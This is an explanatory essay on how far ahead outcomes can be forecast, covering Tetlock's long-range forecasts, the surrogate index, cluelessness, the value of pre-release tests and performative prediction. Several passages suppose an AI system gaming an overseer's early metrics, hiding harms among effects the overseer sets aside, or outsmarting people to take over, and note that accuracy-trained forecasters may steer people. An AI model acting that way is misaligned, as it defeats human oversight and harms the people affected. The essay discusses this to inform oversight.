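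*Chaos in Humans* (AI Impacts, 2023) concludes that chaotic and non-chaotic dynamics occur in people at every scale, from molecules to whole societies, and that we can predict some human behaviour long in advance. If so, we can't use chaos theory alone to determine which social outcomes are predictable decades ahead. We also need a record of how old forecasts turned out.

### Forecasts over decades

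Very few usable records exist of forecasts made at least ten years ahead. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a 2019 review by Luke Muehlhauser, looked for such records and found that many of the forecasts were too vague to score. One from 1964 predicted "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988 without defining "reliable". Others were precise but hard to check. A 1967 forecast gave the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but one of the two later sources counted only people aged 15 and over.

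Forecasters also rarely gave probabilities, so nobody can tell whether someone who was right half the time was overconfident. And there was usually no simple method to compare their forecasts with. A forecast from 1980 put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, about 4% too high, but most of the people who would be alive in 2000 had already been born, and extending the existing trend might have done as well.

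A proper experiment would fix the questions, probabilities and comparison methods in advance, and then take at least ten years to produce results. The psychologist Philip Tetlock started something close to this in 1988. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports how the forecasts turned out. Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 gave probabilities for events within 5, 10 and 25 years. Both groups forecast which countries would openly become nuclear powers, and the 1997 group also forecast which borders would change through war, agreement or secession. Some participants were specialists in these subjects, and the rest were highly educated generalists.

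| | Nuclear weapons | Borders and secession |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists' Brier score | 0.034 | 0.097 |
| Generalists' Brier score | 0.057 | 0.092 |
| Specialists' R² | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| Generalists' R² | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Rise in Brier score per extra year | 0.002 | 0.005 |

The R² values can be calculated from the published breakdown of the scores. Specialists had a large advantage in forecasting nuclear weapons but none in forecasting borders. Forecasts about borders also got worse 2.5 times as fast as those about nuclear weapons.

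The specialists' advantage on nuclear weapons probably came from information rather than more time to think, since everyone had about a minute per country. In 1997 one forecaster wrote that India and Pakistan were close to declaring themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was 5 to 10 years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons the next year, and North Korea did in 2006. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that specialists on borders had less knowledge to draw on, because scientists understand how to build a bomb much better than why borders move. Border changes may also depend more on chance.

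Some of the errors came from faulty calculation. If an event has a 10% chance in each five-year period, independently of the others, its chance over 25 years is

1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%

Most forecasters who gave a five-year probability of 10% or more raised it less for the longer periods than this formula implies. More computation can correct such mistakes, at least when the risk is constant.

The relative success of different methods for combining the forecasts also suggests what limited them. At 5 and 10 years, a method designed for forecasters who each know different things worked best. At 25 years, a simple average, which mainly cancels random errors of judgement, did slightly better. Tetlock and colleagues infer that specialized knowledge may matter less for forecasts that far ahead.

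The study is small, and its nuclear results depend on just three countries that changed status. The researchers also chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, so the scores are weak evidence of how well people can forecast elections or recessions 25 years ahead. And each forecast could be tested against only one history. If the annual risk of nuclear war between 1997 and 2022 had been 5%, the chance of no nuclear war in those 25 years would still have been 28%. Someone who initially thought a 5% risk and a negligible risk equally likely should still give the 5% risk a probability of 22% after seeing no war.

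### Estimating late effects from early ones

When a decision can't wait decades, researchers can sometimes estimate its long-run effect from early results. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) does this by combining two data sets. One comes from an experiment in which some people received a programme and others did not, but only early outcomes are known. The other follows different people long enough to show how such early outcomes relate to the final one.

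From the longer data set, the researchers learn to predict the final outcome Y from the early outcomes S and background facts X, such as a person's earlier employment:

index = E[Y | S, X]

Then they calculate this index for everyone in the experiment. The estimated long-run effect is the average index of those who received the programme minus the average index of those who did not.

They tested the method on GAIN, a Californian programme from the 1980s that helped people on welfare find work. In Riverside, 4,405 people received the programme and 1,040 did not. Over nine years, the programme raised the average employment rate there by 6.4 percentage points. The researchers tried to estimate this effect from the early Riverside data without using the nine-year result. They learned the index from data on 13,725 people in three other places. The table compares their estimates with those from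 a simpler method, which assumes that the average effect so far will last.

| Data used | Assuming the effect so far lasts | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 quarter | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 3 quarters | 10.4 points | 4.2 points |
| 6 quarters | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 12 quarters | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |
| 24 quarters | 8.5 points | 6.4 points |

With a year and a half of data, the index came within 0.3 points of the nine-year result. The simpler method was far too optimistic because the programme's effect faded. The index used evidence from elsewhere on how much of an early gain in employment usually lasts.

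The method depends on *surrogacy*, the assumption that the early outcomes capture every way the programme affects the final one. If a training course gave people contacts who helped them find work five years later, six quarters of employment records would miss that effect. In Riverside the assumption held up fairly well. Records from the first quarter left 5.2 points of the programme's effect unexplained, but records from the first six quarters left only 0.4 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

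The relation between early and final outcomes must also be the same in both data sets, an assumption called *comparability*. The assumption failed the researchers' test. Using six quarters of data, they found that the employment rate over the nine years was about one percentage point lower in Riverside than among similar people elsewhere. The estimate may have remained accurate because subtracting one average from the other removes a gap that affects the treatment and control groups equally. Larger differences between places could cause larger errors. A World Bank blog post gives the example of using Mexican records to predict the long-run effects of a programme in Guatemala.

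Athey and colleagues also calculated what the data would show without these assumptions. If surrogacy might fail in any way, the six-quarter data fit any long-run effect between −18.6 and +12.4 points, so the data alone don't show whether the programme helped. The precise estimate of 6.1 depends partly on an assumption that the researchers could check only because nine years of records existed.

"The Surrogate Index" proposes a library of early measures that have matched long-run results in past studies. Researchers could then use the first six quarters of employment data to estimate a new job-training programme's effects over nine years, provided the programme resembles those already studied.

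### Judging a plan before its effects arrive

Suppose an AI system proposes a ten-year plan to reduce unemployment, and a human overseer has to approve or reject it now. The overseer could run a trial and use an index like the one for GAIN. But if the system knows which early measures the overseer will use, it can design the plan around them. It could, for example, place everyone in temporary jobs that last exactly six quarters. The index would rise because early employment predicted later employment in the past, but the long-run effect might be zero. Surrogacy may therefore fail for a programme designed to score well, even if it holds for ordinary ones.

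Feedback on long-run plans is slow however much compute an overseer has. An overseer needs about 350 completed plans from each of two systems to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 70% and a 60% success rate at the 5% significance level. If each plan takes ten years, an overseer in 2036 will have final results only for plans that began in 2026 or earlier. Much weaker systems will have written most of those plans, so the results may not apply to plans from newer systems.

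A larger model could still improve the overseer's judgement by finding arithmetic mistakes, checking that the steps of the plan fit together, and pointing out side effects that nobody had considered. But it can't supply the missing record of how similar plans turned out. Simulations can produce many outcomes quickly, and Tetlock and colleagues recommend them as training for forecasters, but a simulation shows only what would happen if its assumptions were true.

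The limits on prediction may also restrict an overseer more than they restrict the AI system. Heninger points out that skilled pinball players avoid the chaotic parts of the board by catching the ball on a flipper and aiming it at a ramp that brings it back. A commenter on *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* objected that the behaviour of a ball with no player doesn't show where the limits of skill are. A commenter on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* similarly replied that a capable system would choose plans that don't rely on predicting unpredictable things. *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* accepts that chaos limits what such a system could do, but argues that the system could still outsmart people and take over.

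These objections are right that controlling an outcome can require much less foresight than predicting it. Someone who can correct the ball's course after every bounce needs to predict only one bounce ahead. But if a plan works because an AI system keeps making corrections for ten years, the overseer cannot evaluate the plan by checking one predicted chain of events. The result will depend on what the system steers towards, so the overseer has to predict the system's behaviour as well as the economy's.

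### Are we clueless about the long run?

Some philosophers argue that the problem affects every decision, because even trivial acts have consequences that continue for centuries. *Cluelessness* (Greaves, 2016) gives the example of helping an old lady across the road, which delays other people on their way home by a few seconds. If one of them conceives a child that day, the delay will almost certainly change which child is born. Everything that child and their descendants do is then a consequence of helping the old lady.

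Greaves argues that such effects spread over time rather than fade, because each generation affects who is born in the next. We also can't expect them to cancel out. Suppose an act has a foreseeable benefit of 1 unit and 10,000 independent, unforeseeable effects, each equally likely to add or subtract 1 unit. Those effects will typically add up to about 100 units in one direction or the other, so the act has only about a 50.4% chance of turning out for the better.

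However, each unforeseeable effect is as likely to be good as bad, so together they add nothing to the expected value, which is still +1. Greaves concludes that in such cases we can decide based on the foreseeable effects. A forecaster could therefore know which of two acts to choose even when almost completely unable to predict which will turn out better.

The philosopher James Lenman objects that this reasoning depends on a principle of indifference, which gives equal probabilities to possibilities when we have no reason to favour any of them. The principle can give contradictory probabilities. If all we know about a book is that its cover has a single colour, the chance that it is red could be one in two (red or not red) or one in ten (red or one of nine other colours). Greaves accepts that an unrestricted principle fails but thinks a limited version is clearly reasonable here. *The Cluelessness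 Objection* argues that we have no grounds to think that saving a random person's life is more likely to cause a genocide thousands of years from now than to prevent one.

Greaves considers *complex cluelessness* much harder. In these cases, we have specific reasons to expect large long-run effects, but the reasons conflict and we don't know how to weigh them. For example, a charity that prevents children from dying of malaria may increase the population, or reduce it if parents respond by having fewer children. A larger population may speed up innovation or put more pressure on scarce resources. These effects are not random, so we can't assume they are equally likely to be good or bad.

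*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails, which would make the problem worse than Greaves thinks. If the distinction holds, more computation might help with some complex cases by revealing that one argument is mistaken or that another effect matters more. But how much weight each consideration deserves also depends on how such effects have turned out in the past, and there are very few comparable cases for effects over centuries.

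Another reply is to leave out, or "bracket", the effects we are clueless about. Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025) develop two versions of this idea in *Bracketing Cluelessness*. In one, we judge an act by what is best for the largest groups of people about whom we are not clueless. Both versions can produce circular rankings, with A better than B, B better than C, and C better than A. Kollin and colleagues argue that a suitable extension of the rule to repeated choices prevents anyone from exploiting such a circle. They also conclude that bracketing favours acts with good near-term effects over attempts to improve the distant future.

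An overseer who used bracketing would judge a plan by the effects they can assess and set aside the rest. This works well if the unknown effects are no more likely to be bad than good. It would be dangerous with an AI system that had goals of its own, because the system could choose a plan whose harmful effects are among those the overseer sets aside.

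## Choosing between more compute, new information and a different question

After using the five tests to find what limits a forecast, a developer still has to decide whether to improve it and how. The right remedy depends on the source of the error.

| Main source of error | What can help | What limits the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Too little computation | A larger model, more thinking time or a better training method | The score cannot get below the irreducible error for the available data |
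| Missing inputs | New measurements, interviews or access to existing records | Each extra input makes the relation harder to learn |
| Too few examples | More past cases, or experiments that create them | Cases from the wrong population add little |
| Noise | Forecasting a probability or a group average instead of a single outcome | A decision about one case remains a gamble |

A developer who can't predict which conversations will go wrong may still be able to predict how many will, which is enough to decide how many reviewers to hire. Developers can also sometimes act in ways that need less foresight. All of these options take resources, and a better forecast is worth pursuing only if it could change a decision.

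### What a test is worth

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines the *value of information* as the amount by which a signal could reduce a decision-maker's expected loss if they used it optimally. For a signal S, an outcome Y and a choice of action a,

value of S = min_a E[cost(a, Y)] − E[min_a E[cost(a, Y) | S]]

The first term is the expected cost of the best action without the signal. The second is the expected cost when the decision-maker sees the signal before choosing.

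Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that releasing a new model now would cause 100 units of harm. Delaying the release to find and fix any problem prevents the harm but causes a loss of 5 units. (These numbers are invented.) Releasing now has an expected loss of 0.1 × 100 = 10 units, so without a test the developer should delay and lose 5. With a perfect test, the developer would delay only a harmful model, for an expected loss of 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. No test can therefore be worth more than 5 − 0.5 = 4.5 units.

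A more realistic test might flag 80% of harmful models (its sensitivity) and clear 90% of harmless ones (its specificity).

| Model and test result | Probability | Action | Cost | Contribution to expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, flagged | 0.08 | Delay | 5 | 0.40 |
| Harmful, cleared | 0.02 | Release | 100 | 2.00 |
| Harmless, flagged | 0.09 | Delay | 5 | 0.45 |
| Harmless, cleared | 0.81 | Release | 0 | 0 |

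The total is 2.85, so the test is worth 2.15. For any sensitivity s and specificity c, following the test's result costs

10 − 9.5s + 4.5(1 − c)

Now suppose that one harmful model in five looks exactly like a harmless model in the test data, because it does harm only when its users have some characteristic that the data don't include. Sensitivity then stays at 80% however much compute the developer uses. More compute might still reduce false alarms, and raising the specificity to 100% would lower the expected cost to 2.40, a saving of 0.45. Collecting the missing facts about users could instead raise the sensitivity to 100%, which would lower the expected cost to 0.95, a saving of 1.90. The developer could also catch more harmful models by flagging some models that look harmless, but the extra delays would outweigh the harm prevented.

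Improving a test can be worthless if the result still shouldn't change the decision. With a specificity of 90%, a test needs a sensitivity of at least about 57% to matter, because below that a model that passed would still be risky enough to delay. Raising the sensitivity from 30% to 50% would therefore improve the forecast without changing the decision.

The value of a test also depends on how likely harm seemed beforehand. If the chance were 1% instead of 10%, the developer would release the model even if it could not run the test, and the same test would be worth about 0.27. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) recommends weighing the information an evaluation provides against its burden, using the most recent estimate of the model's risk. If the burden is clearly out of proportion, a less burdensome and less informative evaluation may be the better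 choice.

### Releasing in steps

The example assumes that a delay prevents all the harm. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), which models the release of downloadable AI systems, argues that the value of withholding a model depends on whose access it delays and what that delay prevents. If attackers already have an adequate substitute, withholding the model does not take the capability away from them. In the example, if a delay prevented less than half of the harm, a developer without a test should release the model immediately.

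A developer can also replace some of the forecasting with a trial. Suppose the developer first releases the model to 5% of users, and the wait costs 1 unit. If the model is harmful, the trial causes 5 units of harm, and the developer withdraws the model and pays 5 to fix it. The expected cost is

1 + 0.1 × (5 + 5) = 2

This is less than the 2.85 with the imperfect test, and the developer doesn't have to predict whether the model is harmful. But the trial works only if the harm appears during it, grows with the number of users, and stops when the developer withdraws the model. If the harm appears only after the full release, or if the first users can copy the model and pass it on, the expected loss is 1 + 0.1 × 100 = 11, which is worse than releasing the model to everyone at once.

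Who gets access first also matters. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models release as a game between attackers and defenders, in which a developer can give defenders a new model while attackers are still one generation behind. In its analysis of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, giving defenders a head start was the best choice at every cost it examined. The best length was 12 rounds of the game in one version and 24 in another, so the analysis supports a head start more firmly than it supports any particular length.

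### When helping more people beats a better forecast

Better prediction also competes with other uses of the same money. Perdomo (2023), in *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making*, considers an agency that can help only a share α of a population and tries to pick the people who would benefit most. Let γ² be the R² of its predictions of that benefit. The *prediction-access ratio* is the gain from helping slightly more people divided by the gain from predicting slightly better. If benefits vary widely between people and follow a bell curve, and help is scarce, the ratio is roughly

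γ / α

If 1% of the population gets help and R² is 4%, γ is 0.2 and the ratio is about 20. Helping another 1% of the population then does about 20 times as much good as raising γ by 0.01.

In the same model, if the average benefit across the population is zero, doubling access from 1% to 2% raises the total benefit by 82%, while raising R² from 4% to 9% raises it by 50%. R² would have to reach about 13% to match the effect of doubling access. If the average benefit is positive, the advantage of wider access is even larger.

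With a ratio of 20, the agency should expand access unless helping another 1% of people costs more than 20 times as much as raising γ by 0.01. Perdomo argues that the main way to improve such predictions is to collect new facts about people, since changing the algorithm or buying more compute would help less. Government databases often already hold so many cases that adding more would hardly help. The result applies to help that benefits most people, such as tutoring or vaccines, but not to interventions such as invasive medical tests, where a good prediction also protects people whom the test would harm.

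Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, used records of 274,515 German jobseekers to try to identify the roughly 15% who would be out of work for more than a year. Their best model had an R² of 0.15. An employment agency using it to choose 10% of jobseekers to screen would find 28% of those at risk. Screening 25% would find 56%, and finding three-quarters would require screening about 40%.

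In their mathematical model, a small increase in screening capacity helps at least as much as an equal increase in R² whenever R² is between 0.15 and 0.85 and the agency screens no more people than are at risk. Results from the German data were broadly similar. Better prediction matters most when R² is close to zero, or close to one with enough capacity to screen everyone at risk. They also tried a four-level decision tree, simple enough to print on one sheet of paper. Its R² was 5% lower than the complex model's, and it found 1% to 8% fewer of the people at risk. An agency could make up that difference by screening a few more people.

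### Early-warning scores in Wisconsin

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department used more than 40 facts about each middle-school student to predict whether they would finish high school on time. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) evaluated these predictions for about 215,000 students. The predictions ranked students well. About 97% of students labeled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those labeled moderate-risk and fewer than 70% of those labeled high-risk.

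The researchers used a *regression discontinuity* design to find out whether the labels helped students. The department assigned labels by a fixed cutoff, so students just above and just below it were nearly alike except for their label. Among 1,888 students near the boundary between moderate and high risk, the high-risk label raised the chance of graduating on time by an estimated 4.8 percentage points. The 95% interval ran from −2.0 to 11.6, so the label may have had no effect.

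The researchers then trained one model on all the data and another only on facts about schools and districts. Of the 11% of students whom the full model rated most at risk, 61% graduated on time, compared with 68% for the school-and-district model. Perdomo and colleagues argue that help that raises a student's chance of graduating by five points would do as much good in one group as in the other, so schools didn't need individual scores to target it.

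This argument assumes that help adds the same number of points in both groups. If help instead prevented one dropout in eight, 4.9 more students per 100 would graduate in the first group and 4.0 in the second, and the individual data would have some value. The records don't show which is true. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the state gave schools no set rules for acting on the scores, and nobody systematically recorded what the schools did.

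Targeting whole schools also misses struggling students in good ones. But it allows help that can't be targeted at individual students, such as smaller classes. Dropouts were also concentrated, with five of the state's more than 500 high schools accounting for a tenth of them. Perdomo and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty was finding help that works, rather than the students who need it. A randomized trial could provide evidence on whether tutoring works, which a more accurate dropout score could not.

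The department could have corrected one fault in the scores without new information about students. In groups where 80% of students graduated, white students had scores of around 0.35 and non-white students around 0.6. Schools that strictly followed the scores would therefore have helped white students first, even though both groups had the same risk of not graduating. Recalibrating the scores against past outcomes could have reduced this gap.

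### Forecasts that change the outcome

If a school helps a high-risk student and the help works, the student graduates and the warning looks mistaken. Researchers call a forecast *performative* when publishing it or acting on it changes the outcome. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give a formal definition. Ordinary machine learning looks for model parameters θ that give a low loss on a fixed distribution of cases. In performative prediction, the distribution D(θ) depends on which model is in use, and the aim is a low *performative risk*:

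PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

Here z is a case with its inputs and outcome, and ℓ is the loss, such as the squared error. The parameters appear twice because the model both makes the forecast and affects what happens.

Suppose a student has a 75% chance of graduating without help and an 85% chance with it, and the school helps every student whose forecast is below 78.5%. Any forecast below that threshold leads to help, which makes the true chance 85%, while any other forecast leads to no help and a true chance of 75%. Every possible forecast is therefore wrong, even if the forecaster knows all these facts and has unlimited compute.

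The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that such effects make accurate economic forecasts impossible. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) explain in *Performative Prediction* that three economists answered him in 1954 by proving that a correct public forecast exists if the outcome changes continuously with the forecast. The school's cutoff breaks that condition because a tiny change in the forecast can decide whether the student gets help.

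*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that randomized forecasts can get around this problem. In the school example, the forecaster could publish 78.4% for a random 35% of such students and 78.6% for the rest. On average 78.5% would graduate, which matches the forecasts almost exactly. But 65% of the students would get no help. A forecast of 75% for everyone would be less accurate, but more students would graduate.

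Past data have a different weakness, because they come from a period when some earlier model φ was in use. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split the performative risk of a new model θ into two parts:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

where Risk(θ, D) is the expected loss of model θ on the distribution D. A developer can estimate the first part from past data and use more compute to reduce it. The part in brackets depends on how people respond to the new model, which the old data generally do not show. If a school always helped students below the cutoff, for instance, its records contain no such students who went without help. OpenAI's simulated releases had a similar gap, since they replayed conversations with an older model and could not show how a new one would change what users ask. To fill such gaps, someone has to run an experiment or make assumptions about how people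 respond.

Developers often deal with changing data by retraining the model on the newest cases. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues prove that repeated retraining settles on a *stable* model if the loss function has a suitable shape and the model's effect on the data is weak enough. A stable model does at least as well as any other on the data that its own use produces. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends this kind of result to a broad class of algorithms that learn from one case at a time.

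A stable model can still be bad. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes cases in which retraining leads to the highest possible performative risk. Perdomo's 2025 paper gives a simple example, an event whose probability is always one percentage point closer to 50% than the forecast, or one point above it when the forecast is exactly 50%. Forecasts close to 50% are then almost perfectly calibrated, but their Brier score is 0.25, about the worst possible. Always forecasting 0% gives a score of 0.01, because that forecast makes the event rare.

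Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this second way of being accurate *steering*. If developers reward a forecasting system only for accuracy, training can favour forecasts that make people's behaviour easier to predict, whether or not this benefits them. Developers then have to decide which outcomes they want, as well as which forecasts are correct.
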